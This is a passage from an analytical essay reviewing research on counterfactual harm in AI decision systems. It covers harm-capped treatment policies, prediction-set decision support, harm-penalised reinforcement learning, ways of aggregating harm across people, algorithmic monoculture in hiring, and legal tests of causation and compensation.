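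In 2023, Haoxuan Li and colleagues proposed a "counterfactual no-harm criterion" for policy learning. According to Jin and Egami, methods of this kind usually search a fixed family of policies for the one that scores best on the data. The guarantees for these methods then typically include an error term that grows with the complexity of the family.

Jin and Egami avoid this by making each decision a statistical test of the hypothesis that treatment would harm the patient. The agent treats her only if the evidence against this hypothesis is strong enough. Treatment harms a patient in this sense if she would survive untreated but die if treated. A trial shows only one of these outcomes for each patient, so the method uses observable stand-ins for harm. It selects the past patients whose treatment arm gives the more informative stand-in, scores them with a prediction model, and compares the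 new patient's score with theirs. This comparison gives a p-value, and the agent treats the new patient if it is at most α.

In a randomised experiment, the cap holds for samples of any size even if the prediction model is poor, although a poor model means that fewer people benefit. With data from ordinary practice, the cap holds only approximately, and only with a large sample and a good model of either who gets treated or how patients fare.

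The guarantee alone is easy to satisfy. Jin and Egami point out that treating a random share α of patients would satisfy it. The cap applies to harm as a share of all patients, treated or not, so with α = 5% an agent could treat ten of 100 patients and harm five of them.

Being safe under every possible harm rate can also lower survival. With a 5% cap on harm and only the overall trial results, an agent could give either drug to at most a quarter of patients, since each might harm 20% of those who take it. With the blood test, it could treat everyone in the mostly frail group. Treatment 1 harms nobody, but if the agent limits it to that group, 77% of patients survive, compared with 80% if everyone takes it.

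Jin and Egami tested the method in simulations and in an experiment in which the treatment was an AI system designed to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They report that the method kept harm within the cap. Researchers can count harms directly only in the simulations, where they can generate each person's outcome with and without treatment. For the experiment, their claim about harm depends on the method's mathematical guarantee.

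### Narrowing an expert's choice

Decision support can also do harm by restricting the person it is meant to help. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give an expert a list of possible answers (labels) and require her to choose from it. A classifier scores every label, and the list contains the label with the highest score and any other that scores at least 1 − t, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Raising t can lengthen the list, from one label at t = 0, which leaves the expert no choice, to every label at t = 1, where she works as if alone.

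The system does harm when the expert would have been right without the list but is wrong with it. This can happen because the list leaves out the correct label, or because it includes the correct label but still leads her to pick a wrong one.

Straitouri and colleagues start from the expert's unaided answer and ask what she would have said with the list, while Richens and colleagues start from what happened with the system in use. Straitouri and colleagues consider their version more practical because it lets them estimate the system's harm without deploying it. But averaged over all cases, both definitions give the share in which the expert would be right alone and wrong with the list, so the practical advantage comes from two assumptions about how people use lists.

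Under the stronger assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, an expert who would choose the correct label from a long list would also choose it from a shorter list that still contains it. Harm can then occur only when the list leaves out the correct label, so researchers can measure harm from the answers of unaided experts. No experiment can verify this assumption, because it compares the answers that the same person would give with two different lists in otherwise identical circumstances.

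Interventional monotonicity is the weaker assumption that, on average, experts are at least as accurate with a shorter list that contains the correct label as with a longer one. Straitouri and colleagues checked this with experimental data and found that it held as long as the task was not too easy. But the weaker assumption gives only a range for the harm. The lower limit is the figure under the stronger assumption, and the upper limit adds every case in which the unaided expert is wrong and the list includes the correct label.

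Suppose an expert working alone labels 77 of 100 images correctly. The lists leave out the correct label for six images, four of which she would have got right on her own. Under the stronger assumption, the harm is 4%. Under the weaker one, it is between 4% and 25%, because the lists include the correct label for 21 of the 23 images she gets wrong on her own.

The upper limit can be far too high. At t = 1, the list contains every label, so it changes nothing and cannot do harm. Yet the upper limit equals the expert's own error rate, which is 23% in this example.

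### Choosing the threshold

Straitouri and colleagues set the threshold using conformal risk control, a method that keeps an average loss below a chosen level without assuming a particular distribution for the data. Under the stronger assumption, the method works as follows.

1. Collect n cases with known correct labels and the answers of unaided experts.
2. For a given threshold, count the cases in which the expert was right but the list would leave out the correct label. Call this number k.
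3. Calculate (k + 1)/(n + 1), which treats the next case as if it were certain to be harmful.
4. Find the lowest threshold at which this figure is at most α. Raising the threshold only adds labels to the lists, so every higher threshold also passes.

With 99 cases and a cap of 5%, the procedure allows four harmful cases. With a cap of 1%, it allows none, and no threshold can meet that cap with fewer than 99 cases. The guarantee limits the average harm rate over possible calibration sets and new cases, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold whose harm rate exceeds the cap. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones and on the recorded labels being correct.

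Under the weaker assumption, the designer has to divide α between the two parts of the upper limit. A higher threshold reduces the first part but increases the second, so the procedure gives a range of thresholds, which may be empty.

### Accuracy against harm in two studies

The first dataset contains 32,431 answers from 145 people who labelled noisy versions of 1,200 photographs without help. There were 16 possible labels, such as bear, bottle and truck. Straitouri and colleagues used three noise levels and five classifiers. Nobody in this study saw a list, so the researchers used a statistical model of how people choose to estimate how accurate people would be with lists.

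The second dataset contains 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who did choose from lists. It covers every list that one classifier, VGG19, could produce for images at the highest of the three noise levels. In both datasets, the researchers used 10% of the images to set the threshold and the rest to test it, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

At the highest noise level, people working alone were right 77.1% of the time and VGG19 was right 84.6% of the time. Making everyone accept VGG19's top label would raise accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, but could harm between 0 and 15.4% of cases. AlexNet, the weakest classifier, was right 69.1% of the time, so making everyone accept its top label would harm at least 8% of cases.

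Longer lists cause less harm, but Straitouri and colleagues found that every system with a threshold t below 1 caused some. The most accurate systems caused harm in about 1% of cases. They exceeded a 1% cap, so meeting that cap meant giving up some accuracy. A 5% cap should not require this. At the two lower noise levels, where people alone were right 86% and 90% of the time, there was almost no trade-off between accuracy and harm. The procedure was often stricter than necessary, but less so with larger calibration sets.

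The people who used real lists showed the same pattern, although their accuracy differed somewhat from the model's predictions. But the harm figures in both datasets depend on the untestable assumption. Under the weaker assumption, the upper limit on harm for VGG19 at the highest noise level in the first dataset was about 23% at every threshold, so the procedure could not certify a 5% cap for those images.

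The measure also counts all mistakes equally, which matters much more for diagnoses than for photographs of bottles. Because the cap applies to the average, most of the harm could fall on one group of patients.

### Agents that act repeatedly

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* concerns treatment that continues over time. In its opening example, four patients each receive either surgery or medication at two points. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but does harm in four of the eight decisions. Surgery first and medication second lowers the total to 29 and the number of harmful decisions to two.

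The method uses records of each patient's state, treatment and outcome at every step. It assumes that the recorded state includes everything from the past that still matters and everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and its result. The designer also chooses a reference action and a correlation ρ between a patient's outcome under the action taken and her outcome under the reference. If outcomes are normally distributed, the harm rate is

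Φ((r′ − r)/s), where s² = σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′

Here r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the action, r′ and σ′ are those under the reference, and Φ is the cumulative normal probability. The formula used for Alice's investments gives the harm value from the same inputs.

The choice of ρ can greatly change the calculated harm rate. Suppose a drug improves patients' scores by 10 points more than the reference treatment on average, and scores have a standard deviation of 24 points under both treatments. The harm rate is 38% if ρ is 0, 34% if ρ is 0.5, and zero if ρ is 1. The data cannot show which value is right, so the paper recommends trying several.

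The algorithm first estimates the harm rate for each state and action, multiplies it by a penalty weight β, and subtracts the result from the recorded outcome. It then applies fitted Q-iteration, a standard learning method. This method estimates the value of an action as the current penalised outcome plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step, then repeats the calculation with the improved estimates.

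The paper proves that, with enough data and repetitions, the policy's penalised score approaches the best possible score and its harm approaches that of the best penalised policy. The harm converges faster if one action is clearly best in most states. These results require accurate estimates of the harm rate, and more data will not correct a wrong ρ. The proof covers only linear value functions, whereas the experiments used a small neural network.

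In the simpler of two simulations, a policy that ignored harm had an outcome of 2.304 and an average harm of 0.126. With β = 0.1, the harm-aware policy reduced the average harm to 0.070 and lowered the outcome only slightly, to 2.264. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the harm only from 0.047 to 0.043, but lowered the outcome from 2.060 to 0.981, which is worse than the 1.548 from choosing actions at random.

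The paper also applies the method to HIV treatment, using five years of monthly records and four drug combinations. The 8,916 patients are synthetic, although the paper calls this a real-world application. The ranges below cover values of ρ from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Harm-aware, β = 3 | 5.32 to 5.70 | 12.2% to 13.0% |
| Harm-aware, β = 5 | 5.09 to 5.25 | 8.1% to 11.3% |
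| Harm-aware, β = 7 | 4.90 to 5.10 | 6.5% to 7.7% |
| Treatments in the records | 3.35 | 38.3% |

The paper describes harm falling by about 70% with a comparable outcome. At β = 7, harm falls by 71% to 76%, but the outcome is 16% to 19% lower. At β = 3, harm falls by about half.

The table also understates the uncertainty. It lists a harm rate of 26.8% at every value of ρ for the policy that ignores harm, but by the paper's formula, a fixed policy's harm rate should change with ρ. The evaluation therefore seems to have used a single value of ρ for that policy. If so, the figures do not show how much the estimated harm depends on the assumed value of ρ.

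### Why harm over time is harder to measure

The method compares outcomes one step at a time, starting from the patient's current state, so it can miss harm from earlier treatments that changed that state. Suppose a new drug improves a patient's score by 2 points in the first month but makes her infection resistant, which leaves her score 1 point lower in each of the next 11 months, whichever drug she takes. Over the year she is 9 points worse off than if she had stayed on the reference drug. The method records no harm, because she did better in the first month, and in every later month she was already resistant and would have done equally badly on the reference drug.

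Fitted Q-iteration includes later outcomes in the value of the first month's choice, so the agent takes this loss into account, but only as a lower outcome, with no extra weight as harm. The opposite error is also possible, because an operation that makes a patient worse for a month and better for years counts as harmful in that month.

The paper allows the reference to be a whole policy instead of a fixed action, which suits a clinic whose usual treatment varies with the patient's condition. But the comparison at each step still starts from the state that the agent's treatments produced. A full comparison would follow the same patient through two histories, one under each policy, and compare the totals. This would require assumptions about how her outcomes in the two histories are related over all 60 months, and a single correlation would not be enough to specify that.

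The HIV evaluation has a related weakness because it reweights each month's records separately, according to the treatment given that month. The results therefore describe how the new policy would do in the states that patients reached under the old treatments, which may differ from the states they would reach under the new policy.

### Testing in practice

All of these tests used simulations or stored data, and none involved using a harm-limiting agent in a hospital. The second photograph study came closest because people actually chose from the lists, but the researchers applied the harm limits afterwards. Straitouri and colleagues also mention a Google tool that suggests possible skin conditions. A study found that it improved doctors' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases, but that figure does not show how often the tool led them to replace a correct diagnosis with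 a wrong one.

Even deploying a treatment policy could not directly confirm that it kept harm below a cap, but systems that advise experts are easier to check. Researchers could ask the same expert to label the same image twice, once alone and once with the system's list, far enough apart to forget the first answer. They could use a control group that worked alone both times to measure how many answers change even without a list.

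## Adding up harm across many people

A cap on average harm does not determine who bears it. The simplest way to measure a policy's harm to a population is to add up each person's expected harm, as Richens and colleagues do. Beckers and colleagues argue that this is not always appropriate.

Suppose one policy is certain to harm a particular person, while another gives each of 100 people a 1% risk of the same harm. The total expected harm is the same in both cases, but most people find it worse to single out a victim.

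The sum can also show harm when the distribution of welfare hasn't changed. In this example, a policy moves three people among the same three levels of welfare.

| | Maya | Noor | Omar | Harm since the last round | Harm since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Round 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Round 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Round 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

After three rounds, everyone is back where they started, but an agent that updates its baseline each time has counted 6 units of harm. Maya does lose 2 units in round 1, so the harm counted in that round is a fair measure of her loss, but not of how much worse off the population is. Benefit equals harm in every round, so an agent with any positive λ refuses to make the change, and whoever is best off stays best off.

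### Weighting the probabilities

In the expanded *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues replace expected harm with weighted expected harm:

Σ w(P(u)) × harm(u)

Here u is a possible setting of the background factors, harm(u) is the quantitative harm to one person in that setting, and w turns the true probability into a weight.

They illustrate this with a company that makes driverless cars. A trip at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. A fast, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slow, safe trip 0.9 and death −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed. Only half of the deaths at the limit count as harm, because the others would have happened at the lower speed too. Minimising expected harm therefore favours the slower car, but in the example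 most people want the faster one, even after hearing the figures. If w sets such small probabilities to zero, the expected harm at the speed limit is also zero, and minimising harm favours the faster car.

A simpler explanation for the preference could be that the example overstates how bad death is. If the utility of death were above about −200,000, the faster car would have the higher expected utility without any weighting. The company's position also differs from the driver's because the number of deaths it can expect is not close to zero at either speed. If its cars make ten million trips a day, about ten people die each day at the speed limit and five at the lower speed.

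The formula also has a technical problem, because it weights each setting of the background factors separately. Suppose we add 20 irrelevant coin tosses to the model of treatment 2. Every setting then has a probability below one in a million. If w is zero for such probabilities, the harm of treatment 2 is zero, although the drug kills as many people as before. Applying w to each person's overall probability of harm would avoid this. Richens and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that it is unclear how to choose the weights systematically.

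### Death, headaches and small risks

Weighting also offers an answer to a puzzle from *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross 1998). Most people think that one premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches. They also think that five million headaches are worse than five million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people accept such a risk when they drive to the pharmacy for painkillers. But five million such risks lead to about five deaths on average, which seems worse than one. These judgements form a cycle. Norcross concludes that most of us are committed to giving up the first judgement and accepting that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

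Beckers and colleagues reply that there is no cycle, because the stories behind these judgements involve different risks. The risk that seems better than a headache is the risk of driving, which people know from experience and treat as zero. The risk that seems worse than a death comes from a poisonous gas in a city, and people overweight it because it is new and frightening.

This may well explain the judgements, but about five people die in either story. We could test the explanation by asking people whether they would prefer one death to five million trips to the pharmacy. Anyone who chose the single death would again have cyclic preferences, with the same risk throughout.

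Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, finds a similar conflict in judgements about what we may do. It seems wrong to cure many people's headaches instead of saving a life, but fine to expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure her own headache. Yet if we do that for enough people, one of them will probably die.

### How people perceive a spread of risk

The weights in this debate come partly from Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*. They did not survey anyone about policies. They took a finding from behavioural economics, that people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and worked out which policies would then seem least harmful. One of their weighting functions is

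w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)ᶜ)

where c is between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, one unit of expected harm looks like this:

| People at risk | Risk to each | Expected harm | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 33% | 1 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 11.70 |

Heidari and colleagues prove that, for this function and any value of c, perceived harm is lowest when two people each face a 50% risk. With more harm to distribute, the best policy still concentrates the risk on part of the population. The pattern reverses for benefits, where a lottery open to everyone seems best when there is little to give out and many people want it.

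Heidari and colleagues find similar patterns in real policies. Some American states used execution machines with two switches, which two people threw at once. A computer chose at random which switch delivered the injection and then erased the record, so each executioner had a 50% chance of having killed the prisoner. The United States also changed its military draft. The old system left men uncertain from age 18 to 26, while the new one first called men in the year they turned 20. This change has a simpler explanation, since men who know when they are most at risk can plan their lives. Heidari and colleagues offer such cases only as suggestive evidence, and say they are not recommending any way of allocating risk.

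I think they are right not to. An agent that minimised the perceived harm in the table would let eleven people die for certain rather than have one person die, chosen at random from 100. Weights can also lead to more deaths when people apply them to their own decisions. Beckers and colleagues cite Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 2001, and that more people died as a result.

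The best argument for using the weights is that people have to live with the policies and may reject an agent whose choices they find repugnant. Beckers and colleagues add that ignoring the risk of driving may express a real preference, because people value being able to drive whenever they like. But an agent can include that freedom in its utility function, along with the anxiety that a risk causes, and still use the true probabilities. It would then accept some extra deaths in exchange for freedom or peace of mind only if people valued these enough, and the designer would have to state how much value is enough.

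### Protecting groups

One objection to summing harm is that the sum ignores who gets harmed. Suppose a policy harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 by one unit each. It seems worse if they all come from one poor minority than if they are a random sample of the population. Beckers and colleagues sketch a model in which the designer lists protected groups in advance. The agent adds up everyone's harm and adds a penalty α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population's average by more than a threshold β.

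Take a protected group of 5,000 people, with α = 500 and β = 0.05.

| | Victims chosen at random | All victims from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of harm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average harm in the population | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average harm in the group | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Penalty | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The agent would now accept up to 500 more victims to avoid concentrating the harm on the group. But the penalty is the same however far the group is above the threshold. If 300 of the 1,000 victims come from the group, there is no penalty, but if 301 do, the penalty is 500, the same as for all 1,000. The penalty also depends on which groups the designer lists. If the designer lists only a larger district of 20,000 people that contains the group, the district's average harm is 0.05 and there is no penalty.

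A large α can also give the agent a reason to harm more people. If it harmed another 14,000 people outside the group, the population's average would rise to 0.15, and the group would no longer be more than β above that average. If α is above 14,000, harming these extra people lowers the agent's total.

Beckers and colleagues apply the same idea to Billy, the healthy passer-by whose organs could save five patients. They take everyone's present state of health as the default and conclude that leaving Billy alone harms no one, so an agent that minimises the plain sum of harm already spares him. But as we saw, the patients' deaths fall below that default. If an agent therefore counts them as harm, the sum favours killing Billy unless he has extra protection. Treating him as a protected group of one adds a penalty for killing him. However, the paper also suggests that a designer might protect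 every set of up to five people, which would include the five patients. Both options then incur the penalty, so this agent again compares five deaths with one and kills Billy. It spares him only if the designer lists him as a protected group and leaves out the patients.

### Whether the numbers should count

Some philosophers reject adding up harm across people. In 1977, John Taurek argued that if we can save either one person or five, the numbers alone give us no reason to save the five. Each of the five would lose only her own life, so nobody would suffer a loss five times as large. He would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. His point about suffering is powerful, but his argument also implies that we should toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving a million.

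T. M. Scanlon shares the view that we should justify a choice to each person separately instead of adding up people's losses, but he thinks numbers can break ties. He argues that if one life balances another, adding a person to one side must make a difference, because otherwise we would be treating her as if she weren't there. In *Aggregation and two moral methods*, Kamm (2005) examines this argument and her own, along with Michael Otsuka's criticism of them.

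Full aggregation, at the other extreme, adds up the harm to each person. In Norcross's *Comparing Harms*, the test case is whether we may kill an innocent person to end a vast number of headaches.

For a consequentialist, the answer depends only on which outcome is better overall, so enough headaches could make it yes. The strength of this view is its consistency, since anyone who stops adding harms at some point has to explain where and why. Carlson (2008) argues in *Aggregating harms* that Norcross's main argument for this view relies on a false assumption.

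Limited aggregation is an attempted compromise between adding up all harms and adding up none. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) proposes adding up only relevant claims, meaning those close enough in size to the claims they compete with. On this view, we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but save the one person rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. This matches what many people believe, and it would stop an agent from letting someone die to prevent headaches in others.

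However, the rule can rank options in a circle. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a fifth as large as the competing one, and an agent can prevent one harm of size 1, five of size 0.3, or twenty of size 0.1. The five outweigh the one by 1.5 to 1, and the twenty outweigh the five by 2 to 1.5. But a harm of 0.1 is not relevant to a harm of 1, so the one takes priority over the twenty. A defender of the rule could compare every claim with the largest one available, which favours the five here. The choice between the five and the twenty would then depend on whether someone else faced the harm of size 1, since the twenty would take priority if no one did.

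Joe Horton has raised what he calls a "fatal dilemma" for limited aggregation views. On some versions, adding claims to both sides can reverse the decision even though the side that was winning gained more claims, and stronger ones, than the other. On others, two groups that each win separately can lose when we combine them. Hart argues in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that the dilemma is not fatal, but a programmer would still have to choose which of these results to accept.

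### Prospects and results

Suppose a vaccine spares a million children a week of illness but kills one of them, and nobody can predict which. If we judge the vaccine by each child's prospects, it replaces a week of illness with a one-in-a-million risk of death, which many parents would accept. But if we judge it by results and refuse to let minor illnesses outweigh a death, we have to reject it. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles of this kind would rule out all action, because almost everything we do imposes some risk on others. She concludes that contractualists such as Scanlon have to accept trade-offs that depend on how many people are affected.

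The strongest argument for judging by results is that one child will certainly die, and her death is just as bad even though nobody knew beforehand who she would be. If a test could identify her, vaccinating her would become unacceptable. A designer who judged only by prospects might therefore have a reason not to run the test.

The plain sum avoids this dispute, because adding up each person's expected harm gives the same figure as averaging the total harm over all possible outcomes. Once penalties or thresholds are added, the two methods can give different figures. Suppose a city has 100 neighbourhoods of 1,000 people each, and an agent picks one at random and harms everyone in it. Each resident's expected harm is 0.01, so the group model, which uses expected harm, adds no penalty, even though one neighbourhood will bear all the harm. To penalise this concentration, the designer would have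 to apply the threshold to each possible outcome and then average the penalties.

### One system deciding for everyone

When a single AI system decides for millions of people, one error can harm many of them at once. If 100,000 people each have a 1% risk of harm and the errors are independent, about 1,000 will be harmed. If every decision depends on the same assumption, there may instead be a 1% chance that all 100,000 are harmed. The expected number of people harmed is 1,000 in both cases, but a hospital that could treat 1,000 injured patients might be unable to treat 100,000.

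Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same person. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened all the applications using applicants' results in online games, and reused each applicant's results for up to 330 days. Its models rejected about 42% of applications. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none, compared with about 3% if the rejections had been independent. Of those who applied for ten, 4% were recommended for none, compared with about 0.017% under independence.

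Part of the gap may reflect real differences between applicants, which the researchers could not measure. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which 83,000 invented applications went to 108 large American firms, whose decisions looked independent. But the experimenters had made those applications equally appealing, so separate employers had much less reason to agree. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against the shared vendor than it seems.

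The researchers also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the company's models. Each person got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But in a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of having all of them rejected below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms exclude more people. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people are left without a job whether employers use one algorithm or many. The runner-up at one firm may be the first choice at the next, because the best candidate has already taken a job. Switching to a single algorithm may therefore change who is unemployed but not how many people are, much as the policy in the first table reassigned people among the same levels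 of welfare. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to find and correct.

This is a good reply about jobs, but it depends on people competing for a fixed number of places. When a medical system gives a patient the wrong drug, no other patient gets a better one as a result. Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that several independent algorithms bring more information to a decision than one does. They suggest combining many algorithms into one, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

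Recent tests of language models show how much shared errors can reduce the benefit. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges, which made them worth only about 3.5 independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A hospital that asked several models to check one another's prescriptions could therefore be less safe than their agreement suggested.

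Repeated harm needs a different remedy, because each decision may look acceptable on its own. If long unemployment makes a person harder to employ, ten rejections can do far more harm when they all fall on her than when they are spread across ten people. An agent could account for this if its utility function covered her whole job search. But it would need to know what other employers had decided, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the employment data American regulators now collect cannot be used to link one person's applications across firms.

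## Causation tests in law as models for AI harm

Courts have to settle questions that the formal definitions leave to their users. Before awarding compensation, a judge must decide what caused the loss, what to compare it with, and what to do when nobody can tell how the claimant would otherwise have fared. She usually starts with the but-for test. The comparative account of harm uses the same test for causation, so both fail in the same cases.

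### Two fires

A railway negligently lets an engine start a fire, which merges with a second fire and burns down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so the railway did not cause the loss under the but-for test. In Anderson v Minneapolis, St Paul & Sault Ste Marie Railway (1920), Minnesota's supreme court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage.

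The American Law Institute, which summarises case law as a set of rules, made "substantial factor" the general test in its first two Restatements of Torts. This test gives a sensible result for the fires, but it would be hard to program because it leaves the jury to decide how large a factor must be. A 2010 volume of the Restatement (Third) returned to the but-for test and added an exception for multiple sufficient causes. If several acts occur, and each alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time, each counts as a cause. The timing condition excludes a fire that arrives after the house has burned down.

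In 1985, the law professor Richard Wright proposed a more general test, called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set). Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) translates the test into structural equations. A set of facts is sufficient for a result if, given those facts, the result's equation gives that result whatever values the other variables take. An act directly causes the result if the act and some other actual facts are sufficient together, but those other facts are not sufficient without the act. An act is also a cause if a chain of direct causes leads from it to the result.

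Let the house burn if F₁ = 1 or F₂ = 1, where F₁ is the railway's fire and F₂ is the other one.

1. F₁ = 1 is sufficient, because the house then burns whatever the value of F₂.
2. Without F₁ = 1, no facts remain in the set, and an empty set is not sufficient, because the house would survive if there were no fires.
3. The railway's fire is therefore a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other fire.

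Under the modified Halpern-Pearl test, the two fires, like the two lethal doses, are a cause only as a pair, so for Beckers and colleagues neither fire alone harmed the owner. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) acknowledges that what people ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes under this test. By contrast, the Restatement and NESS count the railway's fire as a cause of the loss. A penalty based on NESS would therefore give Carol a reason not to poison Tom, even if she were sure that Dan would.

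### Where the tests part

Under NESS, an act can cause a result without making a difference to it. Suppose a clerk sends a scan to program A instead of program B, and either program would miss the tumour. The model has variables for the clerk's choice, for whether A misses the tumour, and for whether the hospital misses it. The hospital misses it if A does or if the clerk does not send the scan to A. The clerk's choice caused A's miss, and A's miss was sufficient for the hospital's, so under NESS the clerk caused the hospital to miss the tumour. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl test she did not cause it, because the hospital would have missed the tumour whichever program she chose, even if we hold A's miss fixed.

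To exclude such cases, Beckers adds a condition to form the counterfactual NESS test (CNESS). The act must cause the result along some route, and there must be an alternative act that would not have caused the same result along that route or any part of it. In the clerk's case, the alternative leads directly to the same result, with no intermediate variable. That direct route counts as part of the actual route, so the clerk's act is not a cause.

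| | One of two fires | Alice's theft, with Eve as backup | The clerk's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | No | No | No |
| NESS | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Part of a cause | Cause | No |
| CNESS | Cause | Cause | No |

The results in the clerk's column depend on which variables the causal model includes. If we add a variable for whether program B misses the tumour, her alternative choice leads to the outcome by a different route, so CNESS counts her actual choice as a cause. The modified Halpern-Pearl test does too, because we can now hold fixed the fact that B did not miss the tumour.

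In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) finds a similar weakness in a poisoning case. Julie gives Bob a lethal dose and Jane gives him half of one. Neither NESS nor the modified Halpern-Pearl test counts Jane's act as a cause if Julie could have given him nothing. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane's act becomes a NESS cause and part of a Halpern-Pearl cause. It is hard to see why Jane's responsibility should depend on an option Julie did not take.

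Wright opposes counterfactual analyses of causation and doubts that structural equations can capture his test. Beckers replies that an equation can express what Wright calls a causal law, and argues that three earlier attempts to formalise NESS failed for other reasons. One is in Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). Suppose a supervisor shoots someone only because her trainee lost his nerve. According to Beckers, Halpern's version does not count her shot as a cause of the death, although the victim would have lived without it. This is a serious fault, because nobody disputes causation when the but-for test is so plainly met.

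### A missed tumour

None of these tests helps when the facts are uncertain. Suppose a hospital negligently relies on a diagnostic system that misses a patient's tumour, and she dies. Treatment would have given her a 40% chance of a cure. Of 100 such patients, 40 would have lived, so if a court would award $1 million for each death, the system's mistakes caused losses of $40 million.

Under the ordinary standard of proof, each family must show that the patient would more likely than not have lived. None can, so the hospital pays nothing. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor's delay had cut a cancer patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two. The standard can also make defendants pay too much. If the chance of a cure had been 60%, each of the 100 families would have received $1 million, although only 60 of the deaths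 were avoidable.

Some American courts instead compensate patients for the loss of a chance, mostly in cases of medical negligence. In Matsuyama v Birnbaum (2008), a Massachusetts case about stomach cancer, the jury found that the patient had had a 37.5% chance of survival, and it valued his death at $875,000. His family's award for the lost chance was 37.5% of that, or $328,125. Under this rule, each family in the tumour case would receive $400,000, which is the counterfactual harm as Richens and colleagues define it, with a correct diagnosis as the default action and money as the utility.

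The total compensation is right, but no family receives what it lost. Forty families lose someone who could have been saved and receive 40% of the value of that life, while the other 60 receive the same amount for a death that no one could have prevented. When the outcome was settled also matters. In Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority (1987), a hospital failed to diagnose a boy's hip injury for five days, and the trial judge awarded him damages for a lost 25% chance of recovery. The House of Lords overturned the award because the fall had probably made the hip impossible to save before he reached the hospital. On this reasoning, the 25% described what doctors knew, not a chance that the boy had.

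In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), the House of Lords relaxed the standard for workers who developed the cancer mesothelioma after inhaling asbestos in several jobs. Science could not establish which employer's asbestos was responsible, so the court held each employer liable if it had wrongfully and materially increased the risk. If courts applied this rule to the tumour, the hospital would owe every family the full $1 million, because missing the tumour raised each patient's risk of death from 60% to 100%. English courts have not extended the exception to ordinary medical negligence. In Barker v Corus (2006), the House of Lords made each employer pay only in proportion to the risk it had created, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months.

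Market share liability deals with uncertainty about who caused the injury. In Sindell v Abbott Laboratories (1980), the claimant's mother had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage that about 200 companies had made. The Supreme Court of California allowed the claimant to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. Suppose a hospital used several diagnostic systems and lost the records of which one read each scan. Under the same rule, a company whose system read half of the scans would pay half of the damages, even if its system missed 2% of tumours and its rivals' missed 4%, in which case it caused only a third of the misses.

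| Rule | Per family | Total for 100 families |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | $0 | $0 |
| Loss of a chance | $400,000 | $40 million |
| Increased risk, with full liability | $1 million | $100 million |
| Increased risk, in proportion to the risk | $400,000 | $40 million |
| Loss of a chance, from a company with half the market | $200,000 | $20 million |

### Baselines, duties and scope

The law also sets the baseline for measuring a claimant's loss. Tort damages use a counterfactual baseline. In practice, they cover what she would have had without the wrong, including wages she had not yet earned, though lawyers often describe these damages as restoring her earlier position. Contract damages instead give her what the other party promised.

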